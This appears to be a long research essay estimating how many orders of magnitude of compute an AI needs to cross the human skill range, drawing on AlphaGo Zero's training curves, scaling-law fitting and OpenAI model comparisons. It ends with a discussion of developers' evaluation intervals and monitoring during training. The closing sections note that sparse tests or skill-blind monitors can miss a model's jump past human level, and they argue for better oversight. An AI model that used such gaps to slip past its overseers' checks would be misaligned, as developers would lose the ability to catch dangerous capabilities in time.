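All of these results come from language models trained on fixed text. In self-play, a cooled network would also produce better games to learn from, so anyone trying this with a Go program would have to decide whether each branch learns from its own games or the main run's.

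### Whether to use raw checkpoints

Cooldowns are impossible if the developer has published only a learning curve. Researchers disagree about how far to trust raw checkpoints in that case.

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, recommend using intermediate checkpoints to fit scaling laws. They collected losses from 485 language models in more than 40 families, fitted over 1,000 scaling laws to the smaller models of each family, and used these to predict the loss of the largest. Fits that included intermediate checkpoints predicted much better than fits that used only the final losses. Checkpoints from the very start of training were the exception. For some families, leaving out the first 10 billion tokens cut the error from more than 15% to between 4% and 10%.

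Li and colleagues tried the same thing on their own models and on Porian's. They fitted laws to final checkpoints only, to all checkpoints, and to the checkpoints left after dropping the first 10%, 20% or 50% of training. Using intermediate checkpoints sometimes made the fits more stable and closer to Hoffmann's law, but they call the effect "unreliable" because it depended on other fitting choices.

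The two findings are compatible. Checkpoints provide many more data points, which helps when a fit is noisy, but they can also shift the result. Choshen and colleagues' test is poor at detecting such a shift because its targets include every checkpoint of the largest model after the first 30% of training. Many of the losses to predict were therefore also mid-run losses, so the schedule's effect could largely cancel. They acknowledge that they assumed this effect was negligible.

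Their standard of accuracy is also too loose for measuring the width of a range. They consider a 4% error in the loss about the best anyone can expect, partly because training the same model with a different seed can change its loss by nearly that much. But they cite an experiment in which doubling the training text lowered a model's loss by roughly 4%. A 4% error can therefore amount to a factor of two in compute, or 0.3 OOM, at one end of the range. The effect of the decay may be no larger than 4% either. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, it lowered the best loss at each budget by at most 0.11, which is just under 4% of a loss of 3.

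The recommendation to use checkpoints therefore applies only partly to measuring widths. Checkpoints taken while the learning rate is constant are useful for tracing the shape of a curve. But a checkpoint at one end of the range is a poor match for a finished model at the other, even if the checkpoints fit a scaling law well.

### AlphaGo Zero's learning-rate timetable

In a Redwood Research post, Greenblatt compares raw checkpoints from about hours 15 and 40 of the three-day run and gives learning-rate decay as a reason for caution. Silver and colleagues published the learning-rate schedule, so we can check whether decay affected the result.

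DeepMind lowered the learning rate abruptly twice, after 400,000 and 600,000 updates. The three-day run made 700,000 updates in about 72 hours, or about 9,700 an hour. The 40-day run made 3.1 million, or 77,500 a day. The published schedule continues past 800,000 updates, which only the 40-day run reached, so it evidently applies to both runs.

| Updates | Learning rate | Three-day run | 40-day run |
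|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 400,000 | 0.01 | Hours 0 to 41 | Days 0 to 5.2 |
| 400,000 to 600,000 | 0.001 | Hours 41 to 62 | Days 5.2 to 7.7 |
| After 600,000 | 0.0001 | Hours 62 to 72 | Days 7.7 to 40 |

The learning rate stayed at 0.01 from hour 15 to hour 40. Both of Greenblatt's readings therefore come from before any decay, so decay didn't distort the 0.43 OOM he measured.

Hour 40 is only slightly before the estimated time of the first learning-rate cut, though. If the run made updates just 3% faster than average during the first 40 hours, the cut came before hour 40, and Greenblatt read that hour off a graph by eye. Hour 36, when AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, is a safer endpoint because it is five hours before the estimated cut. From 2,400 Elo at hour 15 to AlphaGo Lee's 3,739 at hour 36, the run gained about 3,500 points per OOM. That is almost the same as the 3,700 up to hour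 40, so the climb was already steep before the learning rate changed.

Even at a constant rate, the cancellation is only approximate. Suppose a cooldown would have added 200 points at both levels. At the run's average pace of 64 points an hour, finished models would have reached each level about three hours sooner, at roughly hours 12 and 37. The width would then be 0.49 OOM instead of 0.43. Nobody has measured the real bonus, but it would have to be much larger than 200 points to bring the width near the 1.6 OOMs that Greenblatt's overall estimate for AI implies.

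Readings from later in the run are less reliable. The 0.55 OOM width for a top level of 4,200 Elo is probably too narrow, because the run reached that level at about hour 53, after the first cut.

The learning-rate schedule also weakens both arguments about the size of AlphaGo Zero's network. Both cuts to the learning rate came after hour 40 of the three-day run, so they probably caused part of the quick gains after that point, which had suggested that the network was not too small.

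Neumann and Gros's evidence for the opposite view was the long, nearly flat ends of the learning curves. But in the 40-day run, the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its starting value by day 8 and stayed there for the remaining 32 days. Such small steps could also explain the slow progress, and we can't tell from the learning curves alone which explanation is right.

Network size remains the more serious of Greenblatt's two concerns about the run, since decay has been ruled out. He notes that the 40-day run's larger network seems to have needed more compute to reach both 2,400 and 4,000 Elo.

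### Checking a checkpoint

Before using a checkpoint as one end of a width:

1. Find the learning-rate schedule and convert it to the units of the learning curve. Without a schedule, treat the width as uncertain by at least a few tenths of an OOM, or more if skill rises slowly with compute.
2. Make sure that the warm-up is over and that the run is past its erratic first stretch.
3. If the learning rate is the same at both ends, use the raw checkpoints for a single-run width. Leave a gap before any cut that is larger than the error in reading the graph.
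4. If the rate fell between the two ends, cool down a branch at the earlier one, or choose a top level that the run reached before the cut.
5. Cool down any checkpoint before comparing it with finished models or placing it on their compute frontier.

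## Correcting a single-run width when no model family exists

Few developers train a large system at several sizes and budgets just to measure how skill grows with compute. Usually they publish the learning curve of one large run, or of two. Rearranging the excess-compute identity gives the correction that turns a single-run width into a family width:

$$W_{\text{family}} = W_{\text{run}} + e_{\text{bottom}} - e_{\text{top}}$$

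We can't calculate the two excesses without a frontier, but we can often bound the difference between them. For AlphaGo Zero, the evidence is a second run with a larger network, a law for the best network size, and slopes from other games.

### Two runs as a family of two

The hours of the 20-block and 40-block runs can be compared without adjustment because the two runs used nearly the same compute per hour. The 40-block network takes about twice as much compute per position, but the 40-day run's hours already include that difference. Doubling them would overstate the run's compute by 0.3 OOM.

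Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research post, judged from the two learning curves that the larger network took more compute to reach both 2,400 and 4,000 Elo, but he gives no times for the larger network. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* gives a rough time for a level in between. It reports that AlphaGo Zero could beat AlphaGo Lee after three days and AlphaGo Master after 21. The 21-day figure must come from the 40-day run, because the other run was shorter than 21 days. If the three-day figure also comes from the 40-day run, the larger network took 72 hours to reach AlphaGo Lee's level, while the smaller one took 36. After adjusting for the larger network's slightly lower compute per hour, that is about 1.8 times the compute, or 0.25 OOM more.

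This figure is unreliable. The article gives the score against AlphaGo Master as 100 to 0, but that was the score against AlphaGo Lee. The article's "three days" may also refer to the smaller network's match after 72 hours.

If the figure is right, the 40-block network's excess compute at AlphaGo Lee's level was at least 0.25 OOM, because the frontier can't require more compute than the 20-block run used. The comparison sets no such minimum for the 20-block network, whose excess at that level could be zero or 2 OOMs.

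The smaller network had played about 2.4 million games when it overtook AlphaGo Lee, and the larger one would have played about 2.2 million. Doubling the network would have saved only about a tenth of the games. Under the two-term loss formula, such a small saving would mean that network size was hardly limiting skill, and that even the 20-block network was far larger than that level required. With both exponents at 1/3, as in the worked example, the 20-block network would have been nearly 30 times the best size for AlphaGo Lee's level. But if the larger network reached that level just half a day earlier, the same calculation gives a factor of about 3.

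The runs differed in more than network size. Silver and colleagues retuned the search settings for the larger network and gave it a transposition table, which lets a search reuse its work when different move orders lead to the same position. They also gave the larger network fewer training updates per game. The smaller network had received about 350,000 updates when it overtook AlphaGo Lee, while the larger one had received about 230,000 after three days.

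Exact crossing times from the 40-day curve would still be useful. If the larger network needed twice the smaller one's compute at 2,400 Elo but only 1.5 times as much at 4,000, its single-run width would be 0.30 OOM instead of 0.43. That would be direct evidence that a larger network makes the human range look narrower.

Even then, two runs wouldn't be enough to locate the frontier. Suppose the 20-block network was the right size for 4,000 Elo. If the least compute needed to train a 2,400 Elo player is half of what the run had used by hour 15, the family width is 0.73 OOM. If it is a hundredth, the width is 2.4 OOMs. Both possibilities are compatible with the two learning curves, because neither run used a small network.

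### Too large for the human range, too small for the whole run

Neumann and Gros found that the optimal network size for Connect Four and Pentago grows as compute to the power of 0.63. If the same law holds for Go, AlphaGo Zero's network was up to 100 times too small for the compute DeepMind used. Greenblatt worries that poor sizing made the crossing of the human range look too fast. He would be right if the network was too large at the bottom of that range.

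The two views can both be right because a network can be too large when its run passes the human range and too small by the time the run ends. If the 40-block network was *F* times too small after 40 days, it was the right size when the run had used 1/*F*^(1/0.63) of its compute. The 20-block network has half as many parameters, so it was the right size at about a third of that compute.

| Shortfall after 40 days | When 40 blocks were the right size | When 20 blocks were the right size | The 20-block network from 2,400 to 4,000 Elo (hours 15 to 40) |
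|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Day 13 | Day 4.4, after its run had ended | Too large throughout |
| 5 times | Day 3 | Hour 25 | Too large, then too small |
| 10 times | Hour 25 | Hour 8 | Too small throughout |
| 100 times | Minute 39 | Minute 13 | Too small throughout |

Greenblatt's worry could therefore still hold if the network ended up two or three times too small, but not if it ended up 100 times too small, because the single-run width would then be too wide.

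Comparing the two runs also gives evidence against the factor of 100. After 36 hours, at about equal compute and the same learning rate, the 20-block program had passed AlphaGo Lee, while the 40-block program, on Greenblatt's reading, was behind it. If skill has a single peak in network size at each budget, 40 blocks were too many for that budget. By the same power law, the 40-block network was then at most about eight times too small at the end of its run.

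Another problem is that Connect Four's size law and frontier slope can't both apply to Go. If the 20-block network was too small from its first quarter of an hour, as the size law implies, it must have climbed more slowly than the frontier throughout the human range. It gained 3,700 Elo per OOM there, so Go's frontier would have to be even steeper, but Connect Four's rises by only 220 Elo per OOM.

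Neumann and Gros's other sign of an undersized network was a long, flat end to the learning curve. The curve that Silver and Hassabis published starts to level off at about AlphaGo Lee's strength and rises slowly after about day 15. But it looks flat mainly because it is plotted against days, and the second half of any run covers only 0.3 OOM of compute. If the program matched AlphaGo Master (4,858 Elo) on day 21, it gained 327 points in the remaining 0.28 OOM. That is about 1,200 Elo per OOM, more than twice the slope of the Hex frontier.

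Neumann and Gros are cautious about the extrapolation because Go has a much larger board and many more possible moves than the games they studied, and players win it differently. They found a lower exponent in Oware. With that exponent, AlphaGo Zero's network would still be too small, but by much less. They also point out that smaller networks take less compute per evaluation during play, which matters when thinking time is limited.

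The extrapolation also assumes that the best network size at a given budget is similar in different games, not just that it grows at a similar rate. Hilton and colleagues found nearly the same growth rates for Dota 2 and a task with handwritten digits, but a network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training in Dota 2 to be compute-optimal. At a fixed budget, the best network for Dota 2 is therefore about 300 times smaller than the best one for the digit task. They suspect this is because of the longer delay between actions and rewards. If that also applies to self-play with search, Go should favour smaller networks than Connect Four, because Go games are about eight times as long.

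### Counting parameters in convolutional networks

How we measure network size could reverse the conclusion. Neumann and Gros's networks are fully connected, so they use each weight once per evaluation. AlphaGo Zero's network is convolutional, so it applies the same small set of weights at each of the board's 361 points. Each layer in its residual blocks has 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 weights, or about 590,000. The larger network has 78 such layers, with about 46 million weights in total, and uses each of those weights 361 times per evaluation.

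Compared with a fully connected network, AlphaGo Zero's network looks 361 times smaller by parameter count than by compute per evaluation. If compute per evaluation determines the best size, a network that seemed 100 times too small by parameter count was actually 3.6 times too large.

Some evidence supports measuring size in FLOP per evaluation. Hilton and colleagues scaled some networks by width and others by depth, and the best sizes for the two groups were far apart in parameters but much closer in FLOP per evaluation. Much of the gap in parameters came from a layer with many parameters and little compute, which they left out of their count for the deeper networks. They suggest using FLOP per evaluation to compare networks that differ greatly in compute per parameter. Zheng and colleagues chose a similar measure for their convolutional networks because the usual estimate of compute from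 parameter counts doesn't apply to them.

Compute per evaluation may not be the right measure for Go either. A fully connected network would have to learn the same local pattern separately at each place on the board, while a convolutional network learns it once, so the two may use the same compute very differently. Until someone measures the best size for convolutional networks in Go, the factor of 100 is too uncertain to use to correct a width.

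### Borrowing a slope from another game

We can also skip the learning curve and divide the Elo gap between the two human levels by the slope of another game's frontier. For Greenblatt's gap of 1,600 points, the result depends almost entirely on which game we choose.

| Source of the slope | Elo per OOM | Width of 1,600 points | Most compute a 2,400-Elo player could need, in AlphaGo Zero games |
|---|---|---|---|
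| AlphaGo Zero's three-day run | 3,700 | 0.43 OOM | 1 million |
| Hex frontier | 500 | 3.2 OOMs | 1,700 |
| Connect Four frontier | 220 | 7.3 OOMs | 0.15 |

The last column is a check on whether a borrowed slope is plausible. The three-day run had played about 2.7 million games by hour 40, when it reached 4,000 Elo. The minimum compute needed to reach that level can't be more than the run had used, so dividing that amount by the width gives an upper limit on the minimum for 2,400 Elo. With the Connect Four slope, a program could match the thousandth-best human using about a seventh of the compute of one AlphaGo Zero game. A network that used a thousandth of the compute per evaluation could play about 150 games with that much compute, starting from random moves. It's very hard to believe that this would be enough, so we can probably rule out a width of 7 OOMs. The Hex slope gives enough compute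 for 1,700 of AlphaGo Zero's games, or 170,000 with a network that uses a hundredth of the compute per evaluation, which is optimistic but not absurd.

All these widths are illustrative, because nobody has measured the frontier for full-size Go. Go may well follow the same straight-line pattern as the games in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, but its slope would still be unknown.

Slopes also depend on how researchers run the rating games. Neumann and Gros let their agents choose moves with some randomness, since two agents would otherwise repeat the same game, and they note that too much randomness shrinks the Elo differences between players. In later work on Connect Four, they varied the randomness and found that the exponent for network size changed, even in a range where the quality of the agents' moves did not. AlphaGo Zero always played its most-searched move in its test games and used 1,600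 simulations a move, compared with 300 in Connect Four and 64 in Hex. The same frontier could therefore have had a different slope under DeepMind's test conditions.

The choice of top level also matters more when the slope is shallow. According to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017), Ke Jie, the best human player, had a rating of about 3,700, 300 points below the top of Greenblatt's range. Using his rating as the top narrows the range by about 0.05 OOM on AlphaGo Zero's curve, 0.6 OOM with the Hex slope and 1.4 OOMs with the Connect Four slope.

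### What range to report

The two-term formula gives a better upper limit than a borrowed slope, because a single-run width can't be a smaller share of the family width than a very large network's would be. Dividing AlphaGo Zero's 0.43 OOM by this share gives the widest family range that is compatible with the run:

| Share taken from | Smallest possible share | Largest family width for Go |
|---|---|---|
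| Language models | 54% | 0.8 OOM |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 37% | 1.2 OOMs |
| Dota 2 | 24% | 1.8 OOMs |

Starting instead from the 0.49 OOM that allows for a 200-point cooldown bonus raises the last limit to 2.0 OOMs.

Greenblatt's reading that the 40-block network needed more compute than the 20-block one at 4,000 Elo gives a lower limit on the family width. If that reading is right, the best network for that level had fewer than 40 blocks, so the 20-block network was at least half the best size. In the worked example, a network half the best size has an excess of 0.09 OOM at the top of the range. Even with no excess at the bottom, the family width would then be about 0.34 OOM.

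A reasonable report for Go would therefore give 0.43 OOM as the single-run width between 2,400 and 4,000 Elo, and roughly 0.3 to 2 OOMs as the family width. The upper part of that range seems more likely, because the games played by the two networks suggest that both were too large at human level. The report would list the 3.2 OOMs from the Hex slope separately, as the width if Go's frontier were as shallow as Hex's. Greenblatt's cautious estimate for AlphaGo Zero, 2 to 4 standard deviations per OOM, corresponds to a width of 0.5 to 0.95 OOM.

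The correction depends on the two-term formula, which nobody has tested in Go and which fits worst early in training. The poor early fit matters most when the range starts with beginners. From hour 3 to hour 40, the single-run width is 1.12 OOMs, and the same shares give upper limits of 2.1 to 4.7 OOMs. I would give those limits little weight.

### An experiment that would settle the width for Go

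A decisive experiment would measure both widths with the same training method and rate all the players together.

1. Fix the training method, the amount of search per move and the two human levels.
2. Choose budgets half an OOM apart, from about 10^18 FLOP to 1.6 × 10^22, which is roughly what the three-day run had used by hour 40.
3. At each budget, train at least five network sizes with three seeds each. Count the compute for self-play and lower the learning rate fully by the end of every run.
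4. Train one large network well past champion level at a constant learning rate, and save its checkpoints.
5. Rate the finished networks and the checkpoints in one pool, and have some of them play people near both human levels.
6. Read off the compute at which the frontier and the large run each cross the two levels.

With 15 runs at each budget, training the finished networks would take about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run and less than the Chinchilla models. Tuning the settings and doing the large run would take additional compute.

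A smaller experiment could remove much of the uncertainty, because the biggest unknown is the minimum compute needed to train a 2,400-Elo player. With training budgets of at most 10^21 FLOP, all the runs together would use less compute than AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. If the minimum turned out to be 5 × 10^20 FLOP, for example, the family width would be at most 1.5 OOMs, because we already know that 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP is enough for 4,000 Elo.

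Using small boards could reduce the compute needed even further, because the same convolutional network needs less than a quarter as much compute per evaluation on a 9×9 board as on a full-size one. Jones fitted a single slope to all the Hex boards, and frontiers from small boards predicted those for larger ones, with errors that shrank quickly as more boards were included in the fit. If Go frontiers on 9×9, 11×11 and 13×13 boards were parallel, their slope would be a much better guide to full-size Go than the slope from Hex or Connect Four.

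Public projects already provide some of what the experiment needs. For ELF OpenGo, Tian and colleagues released their code, trained models and 20 million self-play games from a run with a 20-block network. This is enough to measure a second single-run width in Go, but it covers only one network size. Their code can also train small networks, and they trained some with 5 blocks and 64 filters from scratch in 12 hours to compare two training procedures. Each evaluation takes about 1/64 as much compute with a network this size as with the 20-block one, so finished versions at several compute budgets could supply the low end of a frontier.

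The later checkpoints in their main run may have taken more compute than necessary. They kept each learning rate for 500,000 mini-batches, but judging by win rates, they think 250,000 might have been enough. Halving the training reduces compute by 0.3 OOM, which is most of AlphaGo Zero's single-run width.

Leela Zero, MiniGo and KataGo are also open projects, and their archives are worth searching for networks of different sizes. To count as a separate member of a family, each network must have learned from its own games. If a large network was first trained on games from a smaller one, the compute for those games must be included in the large network's total. The archive also has to record how many evaluations self-play used and whether the learning rate had fallen before each network was saved.

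## Which width applies to a frontier developer

For frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, the family width is usually the right one for planning the next model. Most of their releases are new models, each with its own network size and training length, and each trained with more compute and better methods than the last. The gap in skill between two releases therefore depends on how far apart they lie on the compute frontier. A learning curve shows how skill rises during a single run, after the company has fixed the network size and compute budget.

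### Why releases follow the frontier

Suppose a developer's latest model matches the weaker human in the worked example about network size, and each new release uses ten times the effective compute of the last. The family width in that example is 3.6 OOMs, so the next three releases fall inside the human range and the fourth passes the top. Someone who had only the learning curve of the 64,000-parameter network would get a width of 2.5 OOMs and expect the third release to pass the top.

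That forecast fails because the large network had about 1.1 orders of magnitude of excess compute at the bottom of the range, and the developer's latest release has none. The next release can improve only through more compute or better methods.

The width also affects whether anyone will see a release of roughly human ability. AlphaGo Zero's run went from the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best in 0.43 OOM. If releases are 1 OOM apart and the range is that narrow, there is a 43% chance that a release lands inside it. If the range is 2 OOMs wide, the upper end of the plausible family width for Go, we should expect two releases inside it.

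These distances are in effective compute, and a good part of its growth comes from better methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the training compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, though changing some statistical assumptions could move certain estimates by close to an order of magnitude. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a threefold increase in compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, which multiply to a ninefold "effective scaleup". If growth were split evenly like this, a developer could cross a range 2 OOMs wide in effective compute with ten times the physical compute.

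A newer model doesn't always take more physical compute to train. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training and applied them to a smaller model.

### What OpenAI's models suggest about the width

In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt compared finished models from two series. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, he used exams with a known spread of human scores, converted each model's percentile into standard deviations (SDs) from the human average, and took the difference. GPT-4 was ahead by 0.5 SD on the SAT, 1.0 on the quantitative part of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT, 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE and 1.9 on AP calculus. The verbal GRE figure may be too low because GPT-4 was close to the maximum score.

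The compute figure in this estimate applies the excess-compute correction. GPT-3.5 had about a tenth of GPT-4's training compute, but its low price suggested to Greenblatt that it was smaller than the optimal size for that compute. He therefore judged it equivalent to a compute-optimal model with 10 to 30 times less compute than GPT-4. This range allows for up to 0.5 OOM of excess compute in GPT-3.5 and gives roughly 1 SD for 1 to 1.5 OOMs.

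The other series is o1-preview, o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. It used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earns a reward. Each model did about 1 SD better than the one before on both Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and AIME, a mathematics exam. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt finds a similar factor plausible for the step from o1-preview to o1. The gain is therefore again about 1 SD per OOM of compute.

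The table converts these rates into the width of the 1.9-SD range that Greenblatt used for Go.

| Evidence | SDs per OOM | Width of 1.9 SDs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, exams | 0.7 to 1 | 1.9 to 2.9 OOMs |
| o1-preview to o1 to o3, counting RL compute | about 1 | about 1.9 OOMs |
| Greenblatt's overall estimate | 1.2 | 1.6 OOMs |
| AlphaGo Zero, one run | about 4 | about 0.5 OOM |

Greenblatt's estimate of 1.2 SDs per OOM is above 1 partly because of a comparison with human brains, to which he gives little weight. A brain 12% larger than average (one SD) is associated with an IQ about 0.3 SD higher. Ten times the volume would be about 20 such increases, or 6 SDs of IQ. In his estimate, the same OOM also provides three times as many copies of the model and 1.25 times the speed, so an OOM devoted entirely to skill might achieve somewhat more than 1.2 SDs.

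Greenblatt also offers a version based on rank, in which each OOM improves a model's position among human professionals by a factor of 20. Moving from thousandth to first would then take log(1,000)/log(20), or 2.3 OOMs. He suspects rank may work better than SDs near the top of the human range, where the SD version probably predicts faster progress than he expects. For the best thousand people in a field, 2.3 OOMs may therefore be a better guess than 1.6.

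These numbers are all imprecise. The exam figures compare models with everyone who takes the exam, not just members of a profession, and the gains on individual exams differ by a factor of almost four. Dividing the smallest gain by 1.5 OOMs and the largest by 1 OOM gives a range of 0.3 to 1.9 SDs per OOM. Even the upper figure is less than half the naive AlphaGo Zero rate.

Greenblatt has concerns about AlphaGo Zero's network size and learning-rate decay. He also guesses, from circumstantial evidence, that the original AlphaGo, which started by imitating human games, crossed the human range substantially more slowly than 4 SDs per OOM.

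In 2025, Greenblatt assumed that effective compute grows by about 1.2 OOMs a year. At that rate, a range of 1.9 OOMs would take about 19 months to cross, and a range of 0.43 OOM would take about 4 months.

The o-series may be weaker evidence about the frontier than the GPT comparison. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, meaning they were about equally good at predicting text before the later stages of training. Their overall capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from RL. If OpenAI built the o-series on base models of similar size, the series resembles the learning curve of one network more than a compute frontier. It still shows about 1 SD per OOM, which is weak evidence that AlphaGo Zero's rate doesn't apply to language models even within a single network.

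### The data from 2026

Nobody seems to have published a newer estimate in human SDs per OOM, but in late 2026 developers released something close to the data needed for one. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) reported the pretraining losses of successive OpenAI models, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) later reported Anthropic's.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's data on the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The analysis compares separate models, as a family width requires, but plots them against dates instead of effective compute. The steeper fall could mean that effective compute grew faster or that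 each OOM of effective compute lowered the loss more, and only the second would change the width. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on an index of many benchmarks has risen about 90% faster since April 2024, but it has the same limitation.

Pretraining loss also leaves out a growing part of the progress. Kaplan points out that it doesn't depend on RL. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much this matters for open-weight reasoning models. Among models whose base networks predict text equally well, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, a family width that counts only pretraining leaves out about half of their progress through the human range.

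*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* makes a rougher comparison that does use compute. It combines estimates of models' training compute with task lengths measured by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR defines a task's length as the time it takes a person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Across the models in the post, ten times the training compute went with tasks about five times as long. Across four GPT models alone, the factor was 3.2. A tenfold increase in task length would therefore take 1.4 OOMs of training compute on the first fit and 2.0 on the second.

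In the post's example, Qwen2 72B, a later Chinese model, used about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but could complete much longer tasks, which shows why the fits disagree. Better methods account for part of every gain, so both widths would be larger if measured in effective compute. Task length also doesn't measure the human skill range, since a beginner and an expert may both finish an hour-long task but with very different quality.

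### When one run's learning curve matters

The single-run width matters when a developer's next run is much larger than its last. If the new run has 100 times the effective compute, the finished model can be above the human range even though the previous release was below it. In that case, the only models within the human range are unreleased checkpoints from the new run, and the learning curve determines how long training stays in that range.

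In the worked example, a network of one million parameters passes the bottom of the human range after 1.5 × 10^8 units of compute and the top after 1.6 × 10^10. If the developer trains it for as long as its size warrants, the whole run takes 10^12 units. The network therefore crosses the range between 0.015% and 1.6% of the way through, and a developer who first tested it at 5% would find a model already better than the best human. AlphaGo Zero crossed later and over a larger share of its three-day run, rising from 2,400 to 4,000 Elo between 21% and 56% of the way through.

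A training run with a fixed compute budget has log10(1/*f*) OOMs left once it has used a fraction *f* of that budget, which is 0.3 OOM at the halfway point. If the run reaches the bottom of the human range at that point, the developer can compare the remaining 0.3 OOM with the single-run width. If that width is 0.43 OOM, as it was for AlphaGo Zero, the run would end before reaching the top of the range, unless a final cut in the learning rate made up the difference.

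The single-run reading also applies when a developer continues RL on an existing model, because the network's size stays fixed and its skill rises along one learning curve. Suppose pretraining took 100 units of compute, and the model reaches the bottom of the human range after 1 unit of RL and the top after 10. The width is 1 OOM if we count only RL compute, but about 0.04 OOM if we include pretraining, because the total rises only from 101 to 110 units.

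Both figures are correct, but the RL figure is the useful one for a developer who already has the base model, because it shows how much longer the RL must run. The total matters to a competitor starting from scratch. The difference between the two figures shrinks as RL compute grows. If RL already uses as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises total compute by a factor of 5.5, or 0.74 OOM.

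This also explains why the rate from the o-series shouldn't be used in a forecast based on total training compute. While RL is a small part of the total, a developer can multiply RL compute by ten and add little to total compute. Once RL is a large part, the same tenfold increase requires much more total compute.

Separate RL runs on the same base model are a mixed case. Each run can end with its own learning-rate decay and produce a finished model, but all the models have the same network size. They therefore follow that network's learning curve more closely than the frontier. The curve flattens once the network is too small for the training budget, and the developer then needs a larger base model to keep up with the frontier.

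Such runs could become more important if developers adopted Pachocki's proposal to agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Lorica, summarising Anthropic's response, notes that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of RL. More of the progress through the human range would then come from RL on fixed base models.

### How often to test checkpoints

A developer that tests its model every time compute grows by a factor *k* will on average place

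$$n = \frac{W}{\log_{10} k}$$

tests inside a range of width *W*. Two frontier developers once had rules of this kind. OpenAI's original safety framework promised evaluations at every doubling of effective compute during training, as quoted in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes Anthropic's first policy, which required them after every fourfold increase, including in the middle of a run, and also every three months.

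| Width of the range | Average number of tests at every 2x | Average number of tests at every 4x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 OOM (AlphaGo Zero's run) | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 1.6 OOMs (Greenblatt's overall estimate) | 5.3 | 2.7 |

If a developer tests a model each time training compute grows fourfold, a range of 1.6 OOMs will always contain at least two tests. A range of 0.43 OOM will contain no tests about 29% of the time, so the model could be below the thousandth-best human at one test and above the best human at the next. To place three tests inside AlphaGo Zero's 0.43-OOM range, DeepMind would have had to test every time compute grew by 39%, for example at about hours 21, 29 and 40.

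Which width applies depends on how the developer calculates effective compute. If it multiplies the compute spent so far by an allowance for better algorithms, the single-run width applies. If it estimates how much compute a finished, compute-optimal model would need to match the checkpoint, the family width applies, because the estimate leaves out the checkpoint's excess compute. Under this second method, a steep stretch of the learning curve triggers more tests. The second method is safer, but it requires a compute-optimal frontier to compare with.

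A safety margin measured between releases can shrink in the same way. Anthropic's earlier policy included a "6x scaling buffer", a margin of 0.78 OOM. Two skill levels that are 1.6 OOMs apart on the frontier differ by a factor of 40, well above the buffer. If they are only 0.43 OOM apart during a run, the factor is 2.7, which is below it. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its page of policy changes that its evaluations in one domain weren't explicitly designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict such margins with confidence.

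Anthropic relaxed its testing intervals in October 2024. It kept the fourfold rule but excluded post-training (the stages after pretraining), where it instead allowed six months of improvements to accumulate between tests. It had completed one round of evaluations three days late and wanted to avoid rushed tests that might miss what a model can do, which is a real risk of frequent testing. But the change left continued RL, where the single-run width applies, with no compute-based limit.

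Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, sets its reporting deadlines in months and days. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months, and an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed. These deadlines concern models in public or internal use, so they don't by themselves require a test partway through a training run.

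OpenAI's rules are also less specific than they were. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle" and requires evaluations before deployment, but its description of the process gives no compute interval. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development if a model reaches a Critical capability threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. To apply that rule in time, OpenAI has to detect during the training run that the model has reached the threshold. Outside groups have tested early checkpoints before deployment since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, but this testing helps only if the checkpoints come early enough.

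METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations, including tests during training, among the features that company policies share, though the details differ by company.

In 2026, OpenAI went further than its written intervals require. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, after early evidence that one of them might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI put its largest planned RL run on hold while it ran smaller-scale training and evaluations. It also introduced automated monitoring of RL training that involves tools, starting with detectors that check every token the model produces.

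Continuous monitoring avoids gaps between tests, but it checks for dangerous behaviour, not skill. A model could surpass the best human hackers without triggering an alarm. The smaller runs are more useful for measuring a width. If OpenAI trains them at several budgets and rates the finished models, they provide points on a frontier before the large run begins. The large run's checkpoints then show how quickly it is approaching the levels of concern.

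### Cases that fit neither reading

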